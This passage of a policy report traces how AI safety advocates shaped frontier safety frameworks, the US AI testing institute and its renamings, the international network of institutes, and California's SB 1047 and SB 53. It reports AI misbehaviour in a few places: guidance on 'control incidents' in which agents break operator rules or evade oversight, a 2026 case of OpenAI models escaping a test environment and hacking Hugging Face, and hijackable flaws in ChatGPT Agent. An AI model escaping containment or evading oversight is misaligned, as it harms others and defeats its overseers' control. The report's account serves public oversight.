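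At the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Meta, Mistral, xAI and China's Zhipu. They promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework would define the level at which a severe risk became intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risk below that level, it would "not … develop or deploy a model or system at all". METR later described what 12 companies' published frameworks had in common, which gave regulators a summary of existing practice.

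The promise gained some legal force in 2025, first through the EU's Code of Practice in July and then through California's SB 53 in September.

| Document | What the developer does | If protection is inadequate | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Frontier AI Regulation*, July 2023 | Assesses risks before release | Restricts the release or does not release | A proposal |
| Anthropic's policy, September 2023 | Assigns models to safety levels | Pauses training | The company's own promise |
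| British government, October 2023 | Sets risk thresholds in advance | Prepares to pause | A suggestion |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Publishes thresholds for intolerable risk | Does not develop or deploy the model | A public promise by 16 companies |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Writes a framework and justifies the risks it accepts | Does not proceed until the risk is acceptable | A way to comply with a binding law |
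| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Publishes a framework and follows it | Does whatever its framework says | A law, with fines |

The Seoul commitments had the firmest wording, but nobody could enforce them. California law requires companies to write a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to follow it, but the framework never has to require a pause. The EU's Code goes further by requiring developers that follow it to judge a model's risks acceptable before proceeding. Developers propose their own test for what is acceptable, although the Commission can challenge it.

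The evidence that advocates influenced Anthropic's policy is direct, because Anthropic named ARC Evals as the inspiration. The evidence that they influenced the British government's list is circumstantial but strong, because ARC Evals was a partner of the taskforce and "responsible capability scaling" is very close to its own term. The evidence for the Seoul commitments is also circumstantial but strong, and advocates probably influenced them through the British list. The evidence for the safety chapter of the EU's Code remains direct.

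California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice. This is direct evidence that the companies' voluntary policies shaped the law. The evidence that METR or other advocates shaped it through those policies is circumstantial, because by 2025 the frameworks were as much the companies' work as that of the people who had first suggested them. Companies also had a reason to favor a law based on documents they had written.

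### Anthropic's change of policy

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development" (February 2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy, in effect from 24 February, relies instead on published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports. Anthropic had a serious argument for the change, since a pause by one company does little good if a less careful rival takes its place. But the same argument applied in 2023, when the policy allowed an exception only for an emergency.

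The company that introduced the first policy of this kind showed how easily a developer could change one. Transformer headlined its report on the change "The end of voluntary pauses". The company's new position is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which made no exception for companies without a lead over competitors, but those commitments had no penalties.

SB 53 would not have stopped Anthropic from openly deleting its promise to pause, because it lets a developer change its framework at any time, provided that it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. A Californian regulator could have fined the company for secretly ignoring the promise while it was still in the framework. Supporters of regulation could take the deletion as proof that such promises belong in law, but to prevent it, legislators would have to write the condition for stopping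 into the law and give someone outside the company the power to decide when a developer has met it. This is close to the licensing system that advocates failed to get from Congress in 2023.

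## The US institute and the international network of institutes

Biden told NIST to write guidelines for testing AI in his executive order of October 2023, but he did not create an institute to do it. Two days later, while in Britain for the Bletchley summit, Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute. According to MeriTalk, she said it would "create rigorous standards to test the safety of AI models for public use".

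No law required the institute to exist. The Commerce Department, which NIST belongs to, set it up to carry out the department's duties under the order, according to the department's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023). A later president could therefore close it as easily as revoke the order. The Insights Association's *NIST Launches AI Safety Institute* reports that Congress did give the institute a first appropriation of $10 million, for the 2024 fiscal year.

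### Staff and first tests

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo chose Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser who had worked on the order, as director. Elham Tabassi, who had led NIST's work on the AI Risk Management Framework, became chief technology officer.

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to their major new models before and after release. The agreements were voluntary, and the companies could release a model regardless of what the institute found. That autumn the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then OpenAI's o1. They examined the models' abilities in biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development. In one cyber test, the American institute ran o1 on 40 exercises from Cybench, a benchmark built by Open Philanthropy grantees. It solved 45% of them, while the best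 of the other models tested solved 35%.

Raimondo appointed Paul Christiano head of AI safety in April 2024 to design and run tests of frontier models. He had the technical background for the job, having helped invent the method that companies use to train chatbots on human feedback, and his research non-profit had produced ARC Evals. But he was also a central figure in the AI safety field, and in 2023 he had estimated about a 50% chance of "doom" soon after AI reaches human level.

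A month before the appointment, VentureBeat reported that some NIST employees were threatening to resign over it. They feared that Christiano's ties to effective altruism would compromise NIST's objectivity, and complained that officials had rushed his hiring. The article relied on two unnamed sources, which is reasonable evidence that some staff were unhappy, but not enough to establish how many objected or whether there was a "revolt", as the headline claimed. The appointment went ahead, and no resignations over it became public.

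Companies and scientists accept NIST's measurements largely because they regard NIST as neutral, and Christiano's strong public views on how dangerous AI might become could have weakened that trust. But few people in 2024 knew how to test a model for dangerous abilities, and most of them worked either for AI companies or in the safety field. Hiring from the companies would have created a worse conflict of interest.

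### British, advocates' and NIST ideas in the design

The most obvious model for the US institute was Britain's, which Sunak had announced six days before Harris announced the American one. The US institute followed the British example in its name and its voluntary pre-release tests, and the Commerce Department promised from the start to coordinate with the British institute.

Much of the rest of the institute's design comes from NIST's usual practice of developing voluntary standards with industry and leaving regulation to other agencies. NIST formed a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations to help the institute write guidelines. Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) lists reducing algorithmic discrimination, protecting privacy and authenticating AI-generated content among the institute's other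 planned tasks. People worried mainly about extinction would probably not have chosen those tasks.

The advocates' contribution is clearest in the tests. Any government would want to know whether a model helps with cyberattacks, but testing whether it can do AI research is more typical of people who fear that AI will speed up its own development and escape control. But AI companies wanted government testing too. Anthropic had urged Congress in April 2023 to spend more on NIST's work on measuring AI.

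The evidence that advocates brought about the American institute is circumstantial. It is weaker than the evidence for Britain because the British example and the executive order are nearly enough to explain why the US created an institute. There is direct evidence, however, that advocates influenced the institute's tests, since the Commerce Department publicly put Christiano in charge of testing frontier models and the institute used a benchmark that Open Philanthropy had paid for.

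### The new mandate of June 2025

Kelly left in February 2025, a few weeks after Trump revoked Biden's order, and later joined Anthropic. On 3 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) calls CAISI "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". According to CIO Dive, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

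The center stayed inside NIST. The table compares the tasks announced in 2023 with the current ones in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The current tasks are nearly the same as those of June 2025, except that "SI", for super intelligence, replaces "AI".

| Task | AI Safety Institute, 2023 | The center, since 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Evaluate the most advanced models for emerging risks and known effects | Evaluate "demonstrable risks" to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons |
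| Standards | Develop standards for safety, security and testing | Write security guidelines and help industry develop voluntary standards |
| Discrimination and privacy | Help reduce discrimination and protect privacy | Not listed |
| AI-generated content | Develop standards for authenticating it | Not listed |
| Foreign AI | Not listed | Assess adversaries' systems, including for backdoors, and track international competition |
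| Relations with companies | Work with industry, universities and civil society | Serve as industry's main contact in government for testing |
| Relations with other countries | Coordinate with allied institutes | Resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and seek American dominance of standards |
| Other US agencies | Support the department's work under Biden's order | Develop and run tests with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies |

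Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, saw the change as mostly one of name. MacKenzie wrote in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that the institute's "core mission" would continue, and credited support from lawmakers of both parties, industry and the public. Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition.

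MacKenzie was right about testing for weapons and cyberattacks, which continued, but Carvao was right about most of the other rows in the table. People concerned with discrimination and privacy lost the most, as in Britain, where ministers had removed bias from their institute's priorities four months earlier. The word "demonstrable" also seems to exclude loss of control, which many officials still regarded as speculative in 2025.

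### Testing the strongest models in 2026

The center can still test AI models by agreement with the companies that develop them, and more companies now take part. It renegotiated the earlier agreements to fit Lutnick's priorities and signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). These agreements allow testing before and after release. NIST also lists a joint exercise with the British institute, an evaluation of China's DeepSeek V4 Pro, and an agreement to help test AI that federal agencies might buy.

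At least one company has said publicly that the center's work made a product safer. In 2025 OpenAI reported that the center had found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a way to hijack the agent could have taken control of the user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one working day. The weaknesses were security flaws rather than signs of an uncontrollable model, but outsiders have less evidence of any benefit from most other pre-release tests.

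Some of the institute's work continued through every change of name. Scale AI, a company that prepares data and tests for AI developers, agreed to work with the institute in February 2025, and the two published their first joint benchmark in October 2026. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 models. They typically answered half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. Models often identified a question as potentially dangerous and answered it anyway. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train models on them.

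The center had by then become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump had ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that military guidance applies the new term to the same technologies as before. The new name therefore does not mean that Washington had adopted the safety advocates' fears of superintelligence.

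In August 2026, weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems, the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). CAISI has a role in the framework, but the details are unclear. CBS News reported in September that the administration had not released the text (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

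The center has struggled to keep up with this work. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, published in November 2026, puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, the same as the first appropriation and about an eighth of the British institute's. The Commerce Department hired a director in April and dismissed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, leaving the head of NIST as acting director.

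Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had relayed a report by The Information that three senior officials would move there. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Closer ties to the president might bring the center more money and influence, but they also make it easier for his staff to suppress an unwelcome result.

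That concern is stronger because CAISSI has stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular models. In August members of Congress began asking why. The center still publishes general guidance. In October it helped write *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) with NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency.

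The guidance deals with "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's rules or evade human oversight. It recommends that developers monitor their agents, shut down unwanted activity, check that the agents are contained before resuming work, and notify the government. Safety advocates had warned of loss of control for years, but the subject was missing from the center's 2025 tasks. It probably returned because of the incidents of 2026. No evidence was found that advocacy brought it back.

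None of the ten practices is binding, and CAISSI cannot delay a release. Its parent department has more power. In June Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic, which led to the withdrawal of its Fable and Mythos models. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* described this as "effectively creating a licensing regime". Advocates had failed to get licensing from Congress in 2023, and three years later a Republican commerce secretary came close to it using powers he already had. Axios reports that the controls set off a new confrontation between Anthropic and the administration, but does not mention advocates campaigning for the controls.

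### From Seoul to San Francisco

The international network began at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, where ten countries and the EU endorsed cooperation on the science of AI safety. Raimondo announced the network there, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Safety Institute* page. Its members first met in San Francisco that November, two weeks after Trump's election.

The ten founding members were not equally equipped, and some had no institute of their own.

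| Member | Main body | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | AI Security Institute | Tests models before release and funds research |
| United States | CAISSI | Tests models before release and writes voluntary guidance |
| European Union | AI Office | Enforces the AI Act and can evaluate models itself |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute | Develops testing methods and helps lead joint tests |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | Researches and evaluates AI at a state laboratory |
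| Japan | AI Safety Institute | Coordinates ministries and writes guides to testing |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Funds and conducts research |
| France | INESIA | Coordinates existing state agencies and laboratories |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute, announced in 2025 | Assesses risks and advises the government |
| Kenya | No separate institute at the launch | Took part through its government |

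The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first joint test, which used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. It covered the model's general knowledge, its tendency to invent facts and its performance in several languages. Meta had released the model months earlier, so the test could not affect its release. The institutes wanted to find out whether they would get the same results from the same test. Later exercises compared models' safeguards in ten languages and examined AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks.

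Agents are harder to test than chatbots. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, told the Associated Press that testers used to check only whether an agent had, for example, booked the right flight. An agent can do that and still make a serious mistake along the way, so testers have to examine every step. Ten governments that record those steps differently would struggle to compare their results, so the network's work on methods is fairly important.

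In December 2025, the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from the name as the British and American institutes had done. The United States remained a member, although *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* (Mok, 2025) found little American interest in international cooperation on AI. Technical work on measurement probably suited the Trump administration better than talks about common rules.

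Membership in the network does not guarantee access to models. In September 2026 the British institute wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. The White House had also reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. The following month Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He admitted to The Indian Express (*UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*) that a country relying on another's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

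We found no evidence that advocates influenced the network's creation. People connected to them worked in the two leading institutes, but governments that have just set up similar bodies often link them without anyone lobbying for it.

### Who wrote the International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley also backed a shared review of the science, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. The British government commissioned and paid for it, asked Yoshua Bengio to chair it, and housed its secretariat in the AI Safety Institute. An interim version appeared just before the Seoul summit, the first full edition in January 2025, and the second in February 2026. About 100 experts worked on each full edition, and about 30 countries and international bodies nominated members of an advisory panel.

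Bengio and Daniel Privitera, the lead writer of the first full edition, both came from the safety field and also helped draft the EU's Code of Practice. Safety advocates therefore had a large part in a document that governments treat as a neutral summary. But the report also covered bias, privacy, copyright, job losses and environmental harm, and it stated plainly that experts disagreed about how likely loss of control was. Many contributors came from outside the safety field.

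The report names its chair and writers, which is direct evidence that people from the safety field shaped it. Its effect on policy is harder to establish, partly because the writers deliberately recommended no policies.

### Survival under new governments

The institutes that Sunak and Biden created still test frontier models, although Sunak lost office in July 2024 and Biden left in January 2025. The British institute is in much better condition. It has a larger budget and publishes more, while the American one has depended on temporary leadership and now has less independence from the White House.

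Both institutes kept the work their new governments valued, mainly on weapons and cyberattacks, and gave up much of their work on social harms. They were also cheap, and some of the companies they tested wanted them to continue. OpenAI urged American policymakers to give the center more money and support. Companies may like having an official tester that can't stop a release, and they also benefit from expertise on weapons that only governments have.

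MacKenzie's group and other advocates also supported the American institute, but the evidence that they helped save it is circumstantial. OpenAI's support and the security agencies' interest explain its survival at least as well. The institute still has no secure basis in law, although a draft bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would give it one.

CAISSI's role may also shrink because Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted independent evaluation firms. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil-rights group, asked the Associated Press what government testing was for if companies hired their own evaluators. One answer is that a company can limit an outside firm's access or stop using the firm. But CAISSI also depends on the companies' consent, so it would need a legal right to see their models to do much better.

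## California's SB 1047 and SB 53

SB 53, the California law that requires safety frameworks, replaced a much stronger bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The advocates' role is easier to establish in California than in Brussels, London or Washington, because the legislature's papers list the organisations behind each bill.

### Who was behind SB 1047

In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside organisation that proposes the bill or adopts it as its own. The legislator who introduces the bill, who would be called its sponsor in Congress, is called its author. Sponsors usually help draft the text, recruit witnesses and supporters, and negotiate changes with the author's staff.

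Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, was the author of both bills. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis written for a hearing that April, lists three co-sponsors:

- The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, an Open Philanthropy grantee.
- Economic Security California Action belongs to a group that campaigns for guaranteed incomes and against concentrated corporate power. Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, helped to start the group.
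- Encode Justice is a youth organisation that began by campaigning against the use of algorithms in bail decisions. Its backers have included the Omidyar Network.

Only the Action Fund came out of the AI safety field. The donors gave the organisations general support, and it is hard to find out what any organisation spent on SB 1047, because California's lobbying reports give an organisation's total spending for the quarter and the bills it lobbied on, without dividing the total among them.

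An official document names the Action Fund as a co-sponsor of SB 1047, which is direct evidence that advocates shaped the bill. The evidence that they shaped particular clauses is weaker. For example, the bill would also have set up planning for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, which fits Economic Security California Action's interests better than those of people worried about extinction. It is also unclear who had the original idea, since Wiener had published an outline of such a law, SB 294, in September 2023, five months before he introduced SB 1047.

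### How the bill would have worked

The version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that reached Newsom covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of over $100 million. It also covered versions of these models fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of over $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing thresholds, but the dollar amounts would have risen only with inflation.

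The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm". This included mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from an AI system that committed what would be a serious crime if a person did it. A developer would have had to take these steps:

1. Before training, protect the model against theft and misuse, and be able to shut down the training and every copy under the developer's control.
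2. Also before training, write and publish a safety protocol that set out the tests, the safeguards and the conditions for a shutdown.
3. Before release, test whether the model could cause critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.
4. Withhold the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.
5. From 2026, hire an independent auditor every year.
6. Report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

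The developer would have had to take "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law. If the attorney general sued, the court would consider how good the protocol was, whether the company had followed it and how it compared with those of similar developers. If a violation caused injury, property damage or an imminent danger to the public, the penalty could reach 10% of the model's computing cost, or 30% for later violations, and the company might also owe damages. For a model that used $200 million of computing, the penalty limits would be $20 million and $60 million.

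A new Board of Frontier Models would have approved the regulations on thresholds. Its nine members would have included experts in AI safety, cybersecurity and weapons, and one member each from industry and the open-source community. Cloud companies would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

### What changed before the final vote

The April version of SB 1047 was tougher. It required developers to decide before training a model whether they could rule out dangerous capabilities, and to certify their answer under penalty of perjury to a new Frontier Model Division. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, because developers have to train a model before they can test it. The Senate Judiciary Committee replied that the coalition had misread the bill, which allowed developers who could not rule out the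 danger to train the model as long as they put safeguards in place first.

In July Anthropic wrote to Wiener offering to support the bill if he amended it. The company wanted him to drop the Frontier Model Division, concentrate enforcement on companies whose models had caused harm, and have courts consider the quality of a company's protocol when deciding whether the company was liable. Wiener announced his main amendments on 15 August and said they addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and others in the industry. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* dates the amended versions to 19 and 22 August.

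The amendments removed the division and prosecution for perjury from the bill. They also replaced the duty to provide "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty of reasonable care, and limited the penalties the state could seek before harm occurred. Wiener kept the board, the audits and the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. His statement is direct evidence of Anthropic's influence. On 21 August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain.

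FLI pushed for a stronger bill and partly succeeded. In April it asked for independent audits, arguing that large technology companies "should not be grading their own homework". The Senate Judiciary Committee quoted FLI's suggestion and advised Wiener to consider audits, and the final bill required them. The committee's quotation is strong circumstantial evidence of FLI's influence, though others may also have pressed for audits. FLI also wanted to remove the $500 million threshold for damage from cyberattacks and autonomous crimes, but the threshold stayed in the bill.

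### Supporters, opponents and polls

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate passed it by 30 to 9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Supporters included labour organisations, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and, late in the campaign, Elon Musk. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, warned that the bill would hurt universities and open-source developers.

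Some opponents also questioned the sponsors' motives. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems and might have gained from mandatory audits. He gave up his stake in July 2024, which removed the financial conflict but left open whether the company had affected his earlier advice on the bill.

Both sides cited polls. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found in July that 59% of Californians supported the bill and 20% opposed it. Its question described safety tests and liability for catastrophes but no costs. A poll commissioned by the Chamber of Commerce found 28% in favour and 46% against. Its question included claims that the bill could cost small start-ups tens of millions of dollars in fines and drive companies out of the state. The Chamber's wording was more misleading, because few small start-ups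 could have spent enough on computing to be covered by the bill. But the difference between the results mostly shows that few voters had a settled opinion on SB 1047, so neither poll is good evidence of what Newsom's voters wanted.

### Testing Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He wrote that it could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether people used a system in a high-risk setting, and argued that rules should be based on evidence about how AI was developing.

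Several of these points resemble arguments opponents had been making for months. The table compares them with SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later.

| Opponents' argument | Newsom's response in 2024 | What he accepted in SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| A model's size is a poor measure of its danger | Agreed | The same threshold of 10^26 operations |
| Regulate uses of AI, not the models | Largely agreed | Duties that depend on the model, not its use |
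| Wait for the US AI Safety Institute to write standards | Cited the institute's work and asked for rules based on evidence | Companies describe how they use whatever standards exist |
| Catastrophic risks are imaginary | Disagreed | A law almost entirely about catastrophic risk |

Newsom's objection to regulating by size cannot have been decisive, since SB 53, which he signed, also excludes small models. SB 53 is even narrower than SB 1047, because its strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. His objection that SB 1047 ignored how models are used also misses the bill's reasoning that a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous even if most customers use it to write emails.

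Newsom's demand for better evidence fits both his veto of SB 1047 and his signing of SB 53 more easily, because he had an expert report before he signed SB 53. Another explanation is that he would accept rules on disclosure but not a ban, backed by large penalties, on releasing dangerous models. The evidence that industry lobbying caused the veto is circumstantial. Companies had access to Newsom, and he repeated some of their arguments. But he also rejected the claim that there was no problem to solve, and neither he nor his staff has credited a company with changing his mind.

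### The expert report and the second bill

After the veto, Newsom asked Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Chayes of UC Berkeley to lead a working group on frontier models. Li had opposed SB 1047, which makes it hard to dismiss the group's report as the work of safety advocates. Its lead writers included Rishi Bommasani, the Stanford researcher who had worked on the EU's Code of Practice.

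The group published its final report on 17 June 2025. It recommended that companies disclose more about their models' risks, that the state collect incident reports, and that the law protect employees who raise concerns. It also favoured independent evaluation. It argued that the public should not rely on what companies choose to reveal, citing tobacco companies that had concealed their knowledge that smoking causes cancer. The group asked policymakers to concentrate on "marginal risk", meaning the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do with tools such as search engines.

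Wiener was already carrying a smaller bill, SB 53, which covered whistleblowers and CalCompute. The Senate approved that version 37 to 0, but the vote did not cover most of the rules for developers, which Wiener added in July after the experts' report was published. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the amended bill, *SB 53* (2025), proposed further changes, including yearly independent audits from 2030.

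Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53 too. The third sponsor was the Secure AI Project, led by Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Open Philanthropy. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund was no longer a sponsor.

By September, Wiener had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", according to a second analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), written for a hearing on 11 September. He removed the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million. Instead of publishing their assessments of the risks from models they used internally, companies would send the state confidential summaries. The attorney general lost the power to update the definition of a covered developer. But the definition of a catastrophe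 became broader, with the threshold falling from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) likewise reports that the bill lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. The committee's explanation is direct evidence that the opponents weakened SB 53, but they did not get everything they asked for. The Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations wanted 60 days to correct violations before any fine, and complained that the bill could impose a $1 million penalty for a paperwork error. They also pointed out that Newsom's own experts had warned against thresholds based on a developer's size. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025 despite these objections.

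### What survived from SB 1047

The table compares the bill that Newsom vetoed with the law he signed.

| Provision | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million | Compute threshold kept, coverage changed |
| Safety plan | Must show how the developer will take reasonable care | Must describe how the developer handles catastrophic risks | Weakened |
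| Release | Banned if an unreasonable risk remains | No ban | Dropped |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to carry one out | No duty | Dropped |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None | Dropped |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including events that only raise the risk of critical harm | Within 15 days, mostly after actual harm; within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Weakened |
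| Penalties | Up to 10% of computing cost, then 30%, for the most serious violations | Up to $1 million per violation | Weakened |
| Public body | Board of Frontier Models | None; the Department of Technology advises the legislature | Dropped |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on the most serious safety risks | Weakened |
| Cloud customers | Providers must identify the largest ones | No duty | Dropped |
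| CalCompute | Plan for a public cluster | Plan for a public cluster | Kept |
| Reports on new models | No separate public report | A public report with each new model | Added |
| Models used inside the company | Assessment before most uses | Regular confidential summaries to the state | Changed |

SB 53 mostly requires companies to tell the public and the state what they are doing, while SB 1047 would have let a court decide whether what they were doing was adequate. Advocates kept SB 1047's subject, compute threshold and requirement for a written plan in SB 53, but lost nearly every provision that could have stopped a company from releasing a model.

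Advocacy organisations sponsored SB 53 and Newsom signed it, which is direct evidence that advocates helped bring the law about. The evidence that they shaped its individual clauses is mostly circumstantial. The expert report accounts for the disclosure rules and whistleblower protections at least as well as the sponsors' work does, and companies had already made safety frameworks common practice.

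### Did the veto make SB 53 possible?

Wiener presented SB 53 as carrying out the recommendations of the governor's expert group, which would probably not have existed without the veto. The group's report gave Newsom a reason to sign a law on the same subject without admitting he had been wrong in 2024.

Anthropic also explained its support for SB 53 by pointing to the lessons of SB 1047. In a letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the company said it preferred disclosure to the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". It added that the new bill would standardize practices that it and several competitors already followed, so that none of them would gain by doing less. Anthropic gave up little by supporting the bill, but its support made it harder for others to argue that no developer could accept the law.

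The coalition remained broad, unlike support for licensing in Washington. The committee lists FLI, Redwood Research and other safety groups as supporters, alongside trade unions, privacy campaigners and children's organisations. A transparency law was easier for all of these groups to support.

SB 1047 probably helped SB 53 pass by bringing supporters together and making the later bill look moderate. But its failure may not have been necessary, since Wiener might have passed a disclosure law in 2024 if he had proposed one, and Newsom might have signed it. SB 53 left out the audits and enforceable limits that the sponsors had wanted for good reasons.

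### The law's first year

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Anthropic had published a compliance framework the month before. The law's other regular duties include a public report before or at the release of a new model and confidential summaries of risks from internal use (McGuireWoods, 2025).

The first allegation of a violation came within weeks. In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in breach of its own safety commitments, which SB 53 makes unlawful (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. Tyler Johnston, the watchdog's founder, told Fortune (2026) that a violation would be especially embarrassing because of "how low the floor SB 53 sets". His group had supported the bill, so his criticism carries more weight than an opponent's would. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve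 as a Model* (2025) confirms that only the $1 million limit per violation survived in the signed law, an amount that a company with billions in revenue could easily pay.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the incident and that Wiener considered this gap a mistake.

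The gap exists largely because SB 53 was narrowed in 2025. According to Goodwin (2025), a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The July 2025 draft had included property damage as well. SB 1047 also covered a model that acted without a user's request if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. It would probably have required OpenAI to report the hack within 72 hours. Losing this requirement is a real drawback of the compromise, though a reporting duty alone would not have prevented the attack.

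In August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards", according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). The company had opposed the law, as *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) notes. The hack explains this change better than advocacy does. Newsom changed his position too. Two years after vetoing a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, he ordered research into a "kill switch" for rogue AI agents, according to *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (CBS News). He also signed two more bills on AI safeguards.

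Attorney General Rob Bonta has been more active than the penalties in SB 53 might suggest. He described plans for an AI accountability programme in an interview with Reuters (The Standard, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*). His office opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face hack and then served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November he sued OpenAI, claiming that its lack of safeguards had led to the hack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). California can also use older laws against companies whose conduct harms others, so the lawsuit is not necessarily a success for SB 53.

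Outsiders cannot yet tell how well incident reporting works, because companies' reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services are exempt from public-records requests. The office must publish its first anonymized summary of the reports by January 2027. The Department of Technology has the same deadline to advise the legislature on whether to change which models and developers the law covers.

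## New York, Illinois, federal pre-emption and the 2026 elections

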